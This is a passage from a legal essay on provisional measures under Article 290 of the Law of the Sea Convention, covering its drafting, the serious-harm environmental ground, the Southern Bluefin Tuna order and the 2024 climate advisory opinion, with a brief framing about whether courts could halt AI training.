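# Serious harm to the marine environment as a ground for provisional measures, and whether AI training could have a counterpart

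## Interim orders and the wording of Article 290

Provisional measures are binding orders that a court makes before its final decision, much like interim injunctions in domestic law. They usually protect a litigant by preserving what is in dispute until the court decides the case. Article 290 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 (the Convention) allows a court to order them to preserve the rights of the states in the dispute, and also to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, much of which neither state owns.

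No international court can currently suspend an AI model's training on the ground that it endangers everyone. If states wanted to give a court that power, Article 290 is one of the few clauses in force that they could work from. Judges have been applying it since the late 1990s.

### Why courts act before they decide

Cases between states take years, and a state that expects to lose has a strong incentive to act before the judgment. Mensah, in *Provisional Measures in the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea* (2002), written while he was a judge of that tribunal, explains that interim orders serve both the parties and the court. They give a party some assurance that nobody will change the thing in dispute so much that winning becomes useless, and they help the court avoid issuing a judgment that no longer matters.

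His example is the dispute over cod between Britain and Iceland in the early 1970s. Iceland had announced regulations that would bar British boats from waters they had long fished. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court in The Hague, found that enforcing them immediately would prejudice the rights Britain claimed and might make it impossible to restore those rights in full if Britain won. Iceland objected that freezing the situation could itself irreparably harm the Icelandic nation. Both points were serious. An interim order restrains a state that may have been within its rights, and that state bears the loss in the meantime.

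International courts face a further difficulty with interim orders, one that domestic courts mostly avoid, because a state is subject to an international court only if it has consented. It can do so by a special agreement for one case, a standing declaration, or joining a treaty that provides for the court. When a request for an interim order arrives, the judges have usually not had time to determine whether that consent covers the dispute. If they wait until they are sure, the order will come too late to prevent the damage, but if they act at once, they may bind a state that never consented to the court's jurisdiction.

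Courts have answered these worries with a set of conditions, and Mensah lists those that carry over to the Convention. The court needs prima facie jurisdiction, a preliminary finding that the court deciding the merits would probably have power over the dispute. The matter must be urgent, with a real and imminent risk that the damage will occur before the court can otherwise deal with it. The damage must amount to irreparable prejudice, meaning damage to a party's rights that a later judgment or payment could not put right, although Mensah notes in a footnote that it is an open question whether Article 290 strictly requires this. The order should also be fair to both sides, and it is exceptional relief. Laing (1998), who sat on the same bench as Mensah, took a less restrictive view in *Separate Opinion of Judge Laing*, an individual opinion attached to the first interim order made under the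 Convention. Laing argued for "relatively modest" preconditions and thought it would be "retrogressive" to confine Article 290 to grave situations.

### The courts that can act under the Convention

States that join the Convention accept, with some exceptions, that another member may take them to a binding decision without asking for their consent again. What they keep is a say in where. The Commonwealth's *The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea and Dispute Settlement*, a chapter of a manual on international disputes, sets out the choice that Article 287 offers. A state may declare in writing that it prefers one or more of the following:

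- the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (the Tribunal), which has 21 judges and has worked in Hamburg since October 1996;
- the International Court of Justice;
- an arbitral tribunal, a panel set up for one dispute under Annex VII of the Convention;
- a special arbitral tribunal under Annex VIII, for particular categories of dispute.

If both states have accepted the same procedure, the case is heard under that procedure. If they have accepted different ones, the default is arbitration under Annex VII, unless they agree on something else. A state that has made no declaration is treated as having accepted arbitration.

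The Tribunal also has a Seabed Disputes Chamber, made up of eleven of its judges, which has the same power as the full Tribunal to prescribe provisional measures. The Chamber hears disputes about activities on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which the Convention calls the Area. States, the International Seabed Authority (which regulates mining in the Area), and certain other entities, including companies, can appear before it. The Commonwealth notes that, unusually, the Chamber's decisions are enforceable in each member state in the same way as judgments of that state's highest court.

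As Mensah points out, the power in Article 290 belongs to whichever court or tribunal is hearing a case under the Convention, including the International Court of Justice. The International Court could therefore order provisional measures to prevent serious harm to the marine environment in a Convention case, but could not rely on that ground in a case that reached it by another route.

### Article 290, paragraph by paragraph

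Under paragraph 1, a court may prescribe provisional measures once a state has duly submitted a dispute to it and the court considers that it has prima facie jurisdiction. It may choose whatever measures it finds "appropriate" in order to protect the "respective rights" of the two sides (the rights ground) or to prevent "serious harm to the marine environment" (the environmental ground). The measures last until the final decision.

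In that paragraph, "may" and "appropriate" leave the decision to the court's discretion. "Respective" means that the court must protect the rights of the state it restrains as well as those of the state that asked. The two purposes are joined by "or", which Mensah took to mean that a court could act mainly or even solely to protect the marine environment, with no evidence that any right of the requesting state was at risk. Whether the two grounds are really independent in that way is a separate question.

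Paragraph 2 makes the measures adjustable: the court may modify or revoke them once the circumstances that justified them have changed or gone.

Under paragraph 3, the court may act only at the request of a party to the dispute, and only after the parties have had a chance to be heard. The Convention is narrower in this respect than the rules of the International Court of Justice, which let that court consider interim measures without a request. A state that asks the Tribunal for measures must explain in writing what it wants, why, and how a refusal would affect its rights or the marine environment.

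Once the Tribunal has received a request, though, its rules allow it to prescribe measures that differ in whole or in part from those requested. Mensah thinks this follows from the breadth of the phrase "any provisional measures". But he notes that Judge Shearer suggested in 1999 that the rule might go beyond what the Convention authorises and so be invalid.

Paragraph 4 requires the court to notify the parties, and any other member states it thinks appropriate, of any measures it prescribes, modifies or revokes.

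Paragraph 5 of the article allows interim orders before an arbitral tribunal exists. This matters because arbitration is the default, and the parties can take months to appoint a tribunal after a dispute breaks out. When one state asks the other for provisional measures, the two have two weeks to agree on a court to hear the request. If they fail to agree, the requesting state may go to the Tribunal (or, for activities in the Area, to the Seabed Disputes Chamber), which can prescribe measures if the future arbitrators appear to have jurisdiction and "the urgency of the situation" calls for an order. Once the parties have appointed the arbitral tribunal, it may affirm, modify or revoke those measures.

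Mensah calls this a function that courts do not normally have. The Tribunal issues binding orders in a case it will never decide, to states that may never have chosen it as their court. Those states did consent, but in general terms and years earlier, when they joined the Convention.

Mensah and Laing disagreed from the start about how strict the urgency test in paragraph 5 should be. Mensah reads it as a tighter version of the ordinary test. Under paragraph 1, the judges ask whether harm might occur before the final decision, which could be years away. Under paragraph 5, they ask whether it might occur before the arbitral tribunal is in place, and a danger that is real over five years may not be urgent over three months. Laing, citing the drafting history, read the words only as a rule of courtesy between courts, meant to keep the Tribunal from needlessly asserting authority over another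 tribunal's case. His reading would make it easier to get an order. I think Mensah's reading fits the text better, though the Convention's drafters left little to go on.

Paragraph 6 requires the parties to "comply promptly" with whatever measures the court prescribes. The Tribunal's rules also require each party to report what steps it has taken or plans to take. In *Provisional Measures in the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea* (a later chapter with the same title as Mensah's article), Tomka and Hernández cite a doubt raised by Shabtai Rosenne, a leading scholar of international courts, about what the Tribunal can do with an unsatisfactory report, since paragraph 3 lets it change its measures only when a party asks.

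### Article 41 and the Fish Stocks Agreement

Article 290 was modelled, with obvious changes, on Article 41 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the treaty that governs how that court works. Article 41 gives the Court power to "indicate", if it considers that circumstances so require, any provisional measures that ought to be taken to preserve "the respective rights of either party".

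One change is that a court under the Convention "prescribes" measures, whereas the International Court "indicates" them. Lawyers argued for decades over whether parties had to obey indicated measures. The International Court settled this in 2001 in LaGrand, a case between Germany and the United States, by holding that its interim orders are binding, so the difference in verb now matters little in practice. Tomka and Hernández mention a theory that the Convention's explicit rule influenced that ruling, but they also recall that the Court's predecessor had stated in 1939 that parties must abstain from steps that could prejudice the execution of the eventual decision.

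The threshold also differs, though more subtly. Under Article 41 the circumstances must "require" measures, while under Article 290 the measures must be "appropriate". Laing saw in this some support for his more generous approach. That support is weak, because Mensah reads "appropriate" as a reminder to look closely at the facts of each case.

Only the change of purpose has lasted. Article 41 covers only the rights of the parties, so a state that brings a case to the International Court under another treaty, over a polluted river or a dying reef, has to present the damage as damage to a right of its own. Tomka and Hernández report Rosenne's view that the first four paragraphs of Article 290 codify or restate the Court's law and practice. That view is convincing for the test of prima facie jurisdiction, which the Court had developed in its own cases before it appeared in the Convention, but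 it is hard to accept for the environmental ground, because Article 41 contains no such ground. Laing, who also treated the Court's Statute as the model, described the prevention of serious harm to the marine environment as a concern "hitherto not fully recognized".

States later used the same drafting technique in the Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, which develops the Convention's rules for fish that swim across maritime boundaries or migrate over long distances. Like Article 290, its Article 31(2) gives two reasons for an interim order, in this case preserving the parties' rights and preventing damage to the fish stocks. This covers much less than the marine environment, but naming the shared stocks alongside the parties' rights likewise gives a court express authority to protect them.

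### Where the environmental words came from

The Convention was negotiated at a conference that ran from 1973 to 1982, and the drafting records of its dispute-settlement rules show roughly when the environmental wording was added. In August 1974 nine states, including Australia, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United States, put forward a set of options, recorded as the United Nations' *working paper on the settlement of law of the sea disputes* (1974). It has headings on the applicable law, local remedies and even advisory opinions to national courts, but none on provisional measures.

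An informal group continued the work the following spring; *The 1975 Geneva Session*, an account of those talks, cites a dispute-settlement paper of 1 May 1975. On 21 July the President of the Conference issued his own draft, the United Nations' *Informal single negotiating text (part IV)* (1975), and explained that he had based it to a considerable extent on the group's work. The United Nations' *Revised single negotiating text (part IV)* (1976) followed on 23 November 1976, and its Article 12 contains the phrase in its present wording, "or to prevent serious harm to the marine environment". The phrase had entered the negotiations within the preceding two years, and it did not change in the remaining six.

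Other parts of the clause changed after the 1976 draft. That draft echoed Article 41 in saying that a court "shall have the power to prescribe" measures, whereas the final text says "may prescribe". In the draft, the paragraph granting the power also did not expressly require prima facie jurisdiction. The negotiators added this requirement later. It applies to both grounds, so a court cannot prescribe measures to protect the marine environment in a dispute over which it has no apparent jurisdiction.

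The President's note to the 1976 draft does not explain why the negotiators wanted the environmental words. He describes only his general method, which was to follow the discussions where they showed a clear trend, keep compromises where opinion was sharply divided, and tidy the drafting where it was unclear. He identifies some articles as provisional, chiefly those on the limits of jurisdiction and the make-up of the new tribunal. Article 12 is not among them, which may mean that provisional measures caused little controversy, or only that their wording did not depend on negotiations elsewhere.

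In 1998, Laing explained the environmental ground as an acknowledgement of the vital importance of Part XII, the part of the Convention that obliges states to protect and preserve the marine environment. On this view, it would be odd to impose such duties and then leave a court unable to act while a state did lasting damage by breaching them. The explanation is plausible and fits the structure of the treaty, but it is one judge's inference, made two decades after the draft, in a case about a detained ship in which nobody had asked for measures to protect the sea.

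## Protecting the sea and protecting a party's rights

The two grounds in Article 290(1) have the same preconditions but different purposes. Under the rights ground, the court protects whatever each side might win in the final judgment, while under the environmental ground it asks whether something is about to cause serious harm to the marine environment. The wording of the environmental ground does not mention rights or parties, or require either state to own, use or claim the water in question.

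Laing also noted that measures to preserve rights generally keep things as they are until judgment, while measures to prevent environmental harm usually do so, "but possibly not always". If a state has been discharging waste into the sea for years, preventing harm may mean ordering it to change what it does, which is more intrusive than keeping things as they are.

### Three readings of the environmental ground

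On the widest reading, the environmental ground lets a tribunal act purely in the public interest. A party has to ask for the order, but the order need not benefit that party. Laing took this view in his opinion in M/V "Saiga" (No. 2), the case that Saint Vincent and the Grenadines brought after Guinea arrested a ship that refuelled other vessels at sea. He called the prevention of serious harm a second main circumstance, alternative to the preservation of rights, and put the two "on the same superior level", with irreparable harm as at most a sub-heading. He added that before the Convention, lawyers had not generally regarded environmental protection as a reason in itself for interim measures. The notable exception he found was the scholar Elkind, who was apparently influenced by the 1970s cases against France over nuclear testing.

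Mensah also thought a court could act solely to protect the marine environment. Rüdiger Wolfrum, another of the Tribunal's early judges, gave the broadest justification. Tomka and Hernández quote him as seeing in the clause a change in international law, from a system that coordinates what states do to one that also "recognises and preserves common values of the community of States".

Even Laing wrote that provisional measures are in no way a form of *actio popularis*, a lawsuit that anyone may bring on the public's behalf. He was discussing other ships' alleged encounters with Guinean customs patrols, but the point also applies to pollution. A court may order measures for a public purpose without allowing every state that shares the purpose to bring a case.

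On a narrower reading, protecting the environment is a separate purpose, but the measures must be linked to the claims in the case. Tomka and Hernández supply most of the argument for this reading. They call the environmental aim "a wholly distinct purpose", which sounds like Laing's view, but they also stress that requests for interim measures are incidental and cannot exist apart from the main case. If both points are right, a court may act for the sea only to the extent that the danger is part of the dispute before it. Tomka and Hernández do not explicitly draw that conclusion. They leave open whether a court may protect the environment in a general interest as well as a party's, and they warn judges against using the interim stage to pursue wider policy. They also do not accept that paragraph 4, under which the court notifies other member states of its measures, shows that environmental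 measures automatically concern everyone.

The remaining possibility is that the environmental ground nearly duplicates the rights ground. Article 192 of the Convention obliges every member state to protect and preserve the marine environment. According to a legal memorandum by ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, the Tribunal treated this as a binding obligation covering "any type of harm or threat" in its advisory opinion on climate change. If each state owes this duty to all the other parties to the treaty (an obligation *erga omnes partes*), then each has a right that the others obey Article 192. Any breach that threatens serious harm to the sea would also threaten the other states' rights, so the environmental ground would add little.

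No one seems to defend this reading outright. Tomka and Hernández come closest, in a footnote about the 2001 MOX Plant case, in which Ireland challenged a British nuclear plant. Barboza had claimed that the Tribunal's order in that case embodied a community interest. Tomka and Hernández reply that he may have gone too far, because Ireland had invoked environmental protection as its own right.

States have an incentive to plead this way because it gives them two possible grounds for obtaining measures. In October 2026 Argentina asked the Tribunal to halt the Sea Lion oil project near the Falkland Islands. MercoPress' *Argentina asks the law of the sea tribunal to halt Sea Lion* (2026) reports that one of the measures it requested was that the United Kingdom stop preventing Argentina from fulfilling its own obligation to protect the marine environment there. As worded, this measure would have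 protected a legal position of Argentina's as well as the sea, which carried a risk. According to MercoPress' *Law of the sea tribunal rejects Argentina's bid to halt Sea Lion* (2026), the Tribunal found in November that it lacked prima facie jurisdiction over both the environmental claim and the claim to coastal rights, because each would have required it to decide who owns the islands.

The obvious objection to treating the environmental ground as a duplicate of the ground protecting a party's rights is that it makes the environmental words pointless, and interpreters of treaties try to avoid that result. A defender could answer that the words filled a gap that later law has partly closed, because in 1976 few lawyers would have been confident that a state had a legal right to the protection of remote seas. This reasonably explains why the grounds now overlap, but they would be interchangeable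 only if courts applied the same tests to both.

### Irreparable prejudice and serious harm

Harm can be serious without being irreparable, because seriousness depends on the extent of the damage rather than on whether it can be remedied. An oil spill that kills most of the life in a bay is serious, even if the bay recovers in ten years and the polluter can pay for all the losses until then.

Prejudice can also be irreparable when nothing in the sea is at risk. In July 2026 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the Tribunal (also known as ITLOS) found a risk of irreparable prejudice in *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026). A mining contractor, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), complained that the Seabed Authority was investigating it without due process. The Chamber reasoned that a right to be heard has to be exercised while the decision is being made, and that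 money may not make up for losing it. Irreparability is therefore not simply a stricter version of seriousness, since some harms meet one test but not the other.

The irreparability test also has no basis in the wording of the Convention. Bankes, in *ITLOS, The Enrica Lexie Incident and the Prescription of Provisional Measures*, points out that neither paragraph 1 nor paragraph 5 of Article 290 mentions irreparable harm or prejudice. Courts imported the test, on the view that only interests that damages cannot properly compensate deserve interim protection.

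Laing traced the phrase to a case between Belgium and China in the 1920s and thought it worked well enough for the International Court of Justice's usual cases. He doubted that it suited the Convention, which covers far more varied disputes. For environmental damage, he cited Elkind's suggestion that "unendurable" would be a better label than "irreparable". He also noted that the Convention's negotiators had put "serious" harm in the same sentence as the preservation of rights, which he thought strongly supported the view that irreparability was "inapt for universal use".

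The Tribunal did not adopt Laing's view on the rights ground. By 2010 it required a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice, and it still does. But the way it derived that test supports his view on the environment. Bankes quotes the Enrica Lexie order of 2015, from a dispute between Italy and India over two Italian marines whom India suspected of killing two fishermen. The Tribunal recited only the rights half of paragraph 1, marking the omission with "inter alia", and held that this half implied a risk of irreparable prejudice to the parties' rights. That reasoning does not apply to the omitted half, on the marine environment, which sets its own threshold with the word "serious". Tomka and Hernández likewise regard serious harm as more than an analogy to irreparable harm, because preventing it is an aim specific to the Convention.

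Keeping the tests apart also avoids a puzzle about compensation, because a judge applying "serious harm" can look at the damage itself. If pollution ruins a coastal state's fishery, a court can estimate the loss and say who should receive the money, but if it ruins a stretch of the high seas, there may be nobody to compensate. A judge who insisted on irreparability could argue that all such harm is irreparable, because no payment could make it good, or that none of it is, because the applicant has lost nothing.

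### Does the claim have to be plausible?

On the rights ground, the applicant must also show that the rights it wants preserved are plausible, meaning that they could reasonably exist. The earliest order the Chamber cited for this requirement in July 2026 dates from April 2015. Laing had dealt with much the same question in 1998 without using the word "plausibility". He thought an applicant need not prove its right at the interim stage, and that it was enough if the judges considered the claim to have legal substance.

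Paragraph 134 of the July 2026 order is good evidence that the plausibility test applies only to the rights ground. The Chamber wrote there that the object of its power under Article 290(1), "in this case", is to preserve the rights that the parties claim. It reasoned that it should therefore protect the rights it might later find to belong to either side, and that it could do so only if the rights the applicant asserted were at least plausible. This reasoning does not apply when a court acts to prevent harm to the sea, and paragraph 134 gives no other basis for the test. The phrase "in this case" suggests that the judges knew the object could be different in another case. This is weak evidence, though, because NORI had asked for nothing on behalf of the environment, and the judges may have included the phrase without thinking of the environmental ground.

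Without some test of the applicant's legal case, a state with a hopeless claim could hold up a rival's project for years by pointing to a real danger. The requirement of prima facie jurisdiction screens out disputes outside the Convention, but not bad arguments within it. A court could screen those out by asking whether the respondent has plausibly breached one of its duties to protect the marine environment.

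NORI and the Authority disagreed about what the existing test requires. NORI argued that it only had to show that its rights plausibly existed. The Authority replied that an applicant must also offer some evidence that a violation is plausible. The Chamber found the right to due process plausible, noted that nobody contested it, and did not expressly choose between the two versions of the test.

This choice matters a good deal for the duplicate reading. If a plausible right is enough, any member state can pass the test by citing Article 192. The Authority's version would screen out weak cases. It could also work on the environmental ground, because a court can ask whether a breach is plausible even when the applicant has no private stake in the damaged waters.

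### What the measure must be linked to

In July 2026 the Chamber also required a link between the plausible right and the measures NORI wanted, and it took only one sentence to find that the link existed. On the environmental ground, the applicant may have no right that a court could link to the measure, so the judges would have to drop the requirement or link the measure to something else.

Suppose the Saiga had started leaking oil while Guinea was holding it. Saint Vincent's claims were about the ship, its crew and freedom of navigation, not pollution. If a measure must protect a right claimed in the case, the court could not order anyone to pump out the tanks. It could do so if the danger only has to arise from the situation in dispute. If harm to the sea is a free-standing ground with no such limit, the court could also order measures against a polluting mine elsewhere in Guinea, provided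 that the mine's waste was reaching the sea and Saint Vincent asked for the measures.

That last result is hard to reconcile with Article 290. Provisional measures last only until the final decision, so an order about the mine would expire when the court ruled on the ship. The pollution would continue, and no judge would have decided whether it was lawful. The text therefore supports requiring a link to the dispute, but because the negotiators put the marine environment after the word "or", it does not support requiring a further link to one of the applicant's rights. The wording best fits this middle position, in which the environmental ground has its own purpose and threshold but a court can use it only for dangers connected with the case before it.

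### The definition of urgency in paragraph 177

Paragraph 177 of the July 2026 order is less favourable to an independent environmental ground. The Chamber recited both purposes of Article 290(1) and added that the situation must be urgent enough to require the measures. It then explained that urgency implies a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice "to the rights of the parties to the dispute". Taken literally, this makes every order under paragraph 1 depend on a risk of prejudice to a party's rights, including an order meant to protect the sea. The environmental ground would remain in the treaty but have almost no independent use.

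The rest of the order makes that reading unlikely. In paragraph 178 the Chamber went straight on to the rights that a party claims, and in paragraph 199, on the measures themselves, it quoted only the part of Article 290(1) about rights. The case, one of the first two contentious cases brought to the Chamber (Antsygina, *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*), concerned the fairness of an inquiry. The judges unanimously prescribed measures requiring the Authority to follow due process, which Transnational Dispute Management's *Nauru Ocean Resources Inc v International Seabed Authority* (2026) reproduces in part. The Chamber took its definition of urgency from a 2024 order in a case between Luxembourg and Mexico. It was applying a familiar definition to the one ground that mattered in the case, protecting a party's rights, and had no reason to consider how that definition would work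 for serious harm to the marine environment.

The wording could still cause problems in later cases, because these judges readily repeat established formulas, as the Chamber did when it cited six earlier orders for the test in paragraph 178. A state resisting an environmental measure will probably quote paragraph 177. The applicant's best reply is that the paragraph's definition of urgency is incomplete, and that on the environmental ground urgency means a real and imminent risk of serious harm to the marine environment.

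### A coral bank that the applicant does not use

The three readings differ in the following hypothetical case. State A asks a court to stop State B's ships from trawling a coral bank on the high seas. A has no fishing fleet, its coast is thousands of miles away, and it has no plans for the bank. Assume that the court has jurisdiction and that A is entitled to sue.

Suppose first that A mainly claims the trawling breaches Article 192, and that the coral would need centuries to grow back. A can then get its order under any of the readings. The harm is serious, and the trawling is the subject of the dispute. If A has a right to B's compliance, a later judgment could not repair the harm to that right, because it could not bring the coral back.

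Now suppose that the bank would recover in fifteen years. The harm may well still be serious, but A will have difficulty if the environmental ground only duplicates the rights ground. It must then show irreparable prejudice to a right of its own, which a declaration of B's breach would not put right. The judges must also consider both sides' "respective rights", and B has a working fishery while A has only an interest in seeing the law obeyed. If the environmental ground has its own threshold, A can still succeed because the damage to the bank counts in itself, although B's losses still matter because the measures have to be appropriate.

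If A's main case were instead about a merchant ship that B had arrested in port, only the unlimited free-standing reading would help A, which would do better to bring a separate case about the trawling.

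## What counts as the marine environment and as serious harm

The coral bank example depends on the assumptions that coral is part of the marine environment and that fifteen years of damage to it would be serious. Few judges would dispute either assumption, but the Convention does not define "marine environment" or "serious harm".

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines pollution in Article 1(1)(4), and the UN Environment Programme's glossary entry *pollution marine environment* gives the full wording. Humans pollute the marine environment when they directly or indirectly introduce substances or energy into it that have, or are likely to have, harmful effects. The definition's examples are harm to living resources and marine life, hazards to human health, hindrance to fishing and other legitimate uses of the sea, lower seawater quality and loss of amenities.

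This definition is wide, since energy covers heat and noise and the harm only has to be likely. But it is of limited help in applying Article 290. It does not explain "marine environment", except to say that it includes estuaries, and it sets no minimum level of harm. An oil slick that spoils one beach for a weekend is pollution, but hardly anyone would call it serious harm. Some of the worst damage to the sea is also not pollution under this definition. A trawler that flattens a coral bank removes fish and damages what it leaves behind, but on any ordinary reading it introduces no substance or energy into the sea.

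### The Seabed Authority's definition

The nearest definitions of "marine environment" and "serious harm" are in the International Seabed Authority's rules on exploring for polymetallic nodules, deposits on the deep seabed that contain manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper. The amended rules (International Seabed Authority, 2013) describe the marine environment as including the physical, chemical, geological and biological factors that interact to determine the state of the marine ecosystem, the waters, the airspace above them, and the seabed and its subsoil. Serious harm is any effect of activities in the Area that represents "a significant adverse change in the marine environment". The Authority's rules, based on internationally recognised standards and practices, determine whether a change reaches that level. An Authority text on sulphide deposits defines serious harm in the same words.

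Nobody may prospect for minerals where substantial evidence indicates a risk of serious harm to the marine environment, and a prospector must immediately report any incident that has caused such harm or threatens to. The Authority's power to suspend mining operations in an emergency also depends on serious harm.

These definitions do not bind a court applying Article 290. The Authority adopted them only "for the purposes of these Regulations", and the regulations rank below the Convention. The regulations also provide that terms used in the Convention keep their meaning, so they follow the Convention's usage rather than setting it. A court could still find the definitions persuasive, and it probably should for "marine environment", because that definition describes a physical system and does not depend on mining.

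"Serious harm" is harder to transfer. The Authority's definition covers only activities in the Area, whereas Article 290 also applies to harm from ships, fishing boats and factories on land. The definition also relies on the Authority's rules to set the threshold, and the Authority has no rules for trawling or sewage. Without the parts that concern mining, only "significant adverse change" remains. That phrase still gives a judge some guidance, since it calls for comparing the sea as it would be with and without the activity and does not require the change to be permanent.

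But it also explains one adjective with another, and the two may not be equivalent. Laing pointed out in 1999 that the Convention in various places takes account of harm only when it is "serious", "significant", "substantial" or "major". Article 206, for example, requires a state to assess a planned activity when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the activity may cause "significant and harmful changes" to the marine environment. It would be odd if the level of harm that triggers a study were also enough for a court to halt the project. A respondent could fairly argue that "serious" in Article 290 means something worse than "significant", although the text doesn't specify how much worse.

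Scientists and lobbyists have been trying to define serious harm for seabed mining. *Defining “serious harm” to the marine environment* examines thresholds and indicators that could show when a change is significant. *To mine or not to mine the deep seabed* (2024) describes how environmental groups and mining contractors tried to shape the definition in the Authority's draft rules on commercial extraction between 2014 and 2019. The environmental groups seem to have had more influence on the wording, but the term remained largely undefined.

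Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, have since proposed a traffic-light scheme for nodule mining in the Pacific. Marine Technology News' *Seabed Mining* reports that green means minor impacts, orange moderate ones and red "major, irreversible damage". The scheme would be a poor guide to Article 290, though a regulator may find it convenient. Damage that is major but reversible, like the coral bank that grows back in fifteen years, does not clearly fit any of the three colours. A court that treated only red as serious would also bring back the irreversibility requirement that the drafters left out of the environmental ground.

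### Southern bluefin tuna

The best evidence of how judges understand these words comes from a dispute over southern bluefin tuna, a species that migrates over long distances. Australia, New Zealand and Japan all fished for it, and a 1993 treaty set up a commission in which they agreed national catch allocations. Japan ran a pilot programme of experimental fishing in 1998 and planned further programmes for each year from 1999 to 2001. It argued that it needed them to assess more reliably whether the stock could recover. Australia and New Zealand considered the experimental fishing to be catch beyond the agreed allocations, which the stock could not sustain.

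They began arbitration on 15 July 1999, and on 30 July they asked the Tribunal for provisional measures until the arbitrators were in place. They wanted Japan to stop the experimental fishing immediately and to keep to its last agreed allocation, minus what it had already caught in the experiments. Japan replied that the disagreement was scientific rather than legal, and that in any case it arose under the 1993 treaty and not under the Convention. It asked the Tribunal to refuse the measures or, failing that, to order all three countries back to negotiations for six months, with a panel of independent scientists to resolve any remaining disagreements.

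ITLOS issued its order in the *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases (New Zealand v. Japan; Australia v. Japan)* (1999) four weeks after the request. It found that the parties also differed on points of law and that the 1993 treaty did not prevent the applicants from relying on the Convention. It then cited both grounds in Article 290(1) and stated that "the conservation of the living resources of the sea" is an element in protecting and preserving the marine environment. The environmental ground can therefore cover harm to fish stocks.

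The parties agreed that the stock was severely depleted, at its lowest level in history, and a cause for serious biological concern, but they disagreed about almost everything else in the science. Japan maintained that its programme posed no further threat, while the applicants argued that it could endanger the stock's existence. The Tribunal could not conclusively assess the evidence, but it found that measures were urgently needed to preserve the rights of the parties and to "avert further deterioration" of the stock. How a court should handle such disputed science is a question of proof, separate from the question of what counts as serious harm.

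The Tribunal voted 18 to 4 to cap each country's annual catch at the level last agreed: 5,265 tonnes for Australia, 6,065 for Japan and 420 for New Zealand. Australia and New Zealand had asked for limits only on Japan, but the cap applied to them too. The 1999 experimental catch had to be taken into account in calculating the totals for 1999 and 2000. A country could run a later experiment only with the consent of the other two, unless the catch came out of its own allocation. Japan's agent had promised that the 1999 programme would end by 31 August, four days after the order, and the Tribunal let it finish. The Tribunal still ordered the measures because Japan had made no promise about the following years.

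Two features of this reasoning limit what later applicants can take from it. The Tribunal's order did not define serious harm or expressly find that serious harm to the marine environment was about to happen. The judges use the phrase when they recite Article 290, and again, about the stock, when they urge the parties to act with "prudence and caution". The finding that supports the measures refers instead to "further deterioration", which could mean something milder. That finding also joins the two grounds with "and". Because the applicants were claiming rights to the conservation of the same fish, the judges did not have to decide whether the danger to the stock would have been enough on its own.

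Judge Tullio Treves voted for every measure but thought the order should have been clearer. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Treves* (1999), he argued that the right standard was the prevention of serious harm to the tuna stock, even though the applicants sought to protect their rights, because those rights concerned the conservation of that stock. This is an attractive way to handle cases where the grounds overlap. A state whose claim is about conservation has to meet the environmental threshold but need not also show irreparable prejudice.

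Treves also explained how a gradual decline can be serious. He thought it uncertain and unlikely that the stock would collapse in the few months before the arbitrators could act, but he held that the trend had to be stopped. Each step in the deterioration could count as serious harm "because of its cumulative effect towards the collapse of the stock". Without such an argument, a respondent could defend every season's catch as too small to matter until the stock was gone. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vukas*, Vukas (1999) shared the concern for the tuna's survival but was not persuaded that the case was urgent, and he voted against every measure.

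Laing had been the keenest advocate of the environmental ground a year earlier, but here he was hesitant. He read the order as treating serious harm to the marine environment as perhaps the crucial criterion, and he urged prudence. He said scientists might disagree about whether harm to living resources is the kind of environmental harm that Article 290 covers. Article 194(5), which requires states to protect rare or fragile ecosystems and the habitats of threatened species, implies that living resources are part of the marine environment, but he did not think it settled the matter. He concluded that the rights ground should remain the "main engine" for measures about fish.

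This worry has some basis, because every fishery changes the stock it exploits. If every dispute over quotas counted as a dispute about the marine environment, a state could use the environmental ground to seek a bigger share of the catch. The requirement that harm be "serious" is the natural safeguard. It was easy to meet in 1999 because nobody disputed how depleted the stock was, but a disagreement over how to divide a healthy stock should not meet it. As Treves noted, the Fish Stocks Agreement sets a lower bar, because its clause on interim measures refers only to "damage".

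The order lasted less than a year. On 4 August 2000 the arbitral tribunal decided that it had no jurisdiction, because it read the disputes clause of the 1993 treaty as excluding the Convention's compulsory procedures, and it revoked the measures. The Tribunal had rejected Japan's objection based on that treaty, but only on a first look. The award did not affect the statement that conserving living resources is part of protecting the marine environment. Because the case ended on jurisdiction, no judge ever decided whether Japan's fishing was unlawful or had harmed the stock.

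### Greenhouse gases as pollution

A quarter of a century later, ITLOS's *Advisory Opinion* (2024), delivered on 21 May, addressed a much larger source of harm. It answered questions from a commission of small island states about what the Convention obliges states to do about climate change. According to its press release, the Tribunal replied unanimously that greenhouse gases emitted into the atmosphere by human activity are pollution of the marine environment.

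The judges reached this result by applying the definition in Article 1. According to ClientEarth, they drew three conditions from it, all of which must be met. There must be a substance or energy, humans must introduce it into the marine environment, directly or indirectly, and the result must be harmful or likely to be. Carbon dioxide fits fairly easily. It is a substance, the sea absorbs it from the air, and it makes the water more acidic. The word "indirectly" is important here because people release the gas into the air rather than straight into the sea.

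The 1982 Convention does not use the term "climate change". *A Commentary on ITLOS' Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), explains that the Tribunal looked to other rules that address the subject, including the UN climate convention, and treated the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as authoritative assessments of the science. A state in a later case would therefore have trouble arguing that emissions do not harm the sea.

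According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Harm and the Marine Environment*, states must take all necessary measures to control this pollution. They must also protect the sea from the effects of climate change, which the commission's question described as including ocean warming, sea level rise and acidification. The opinion deals with these under Article 192, among other provisions. The duty in that article extends to any type of harm, so the harm need not be pollution or come from a single event.

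That breadth does not carry over directly to Article 290, because the environmental ground requires serious harm and the general duty has no such threshold. The opinion widens the kinds of harm that an applicant can plead, but the applicant must still show just as much harm. An advisory opinion also does not bind anyone as a judgment would. The commission had asked what states must do, not what a court may order one of them to do while a case is pending.

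### Restraining one state's emissions

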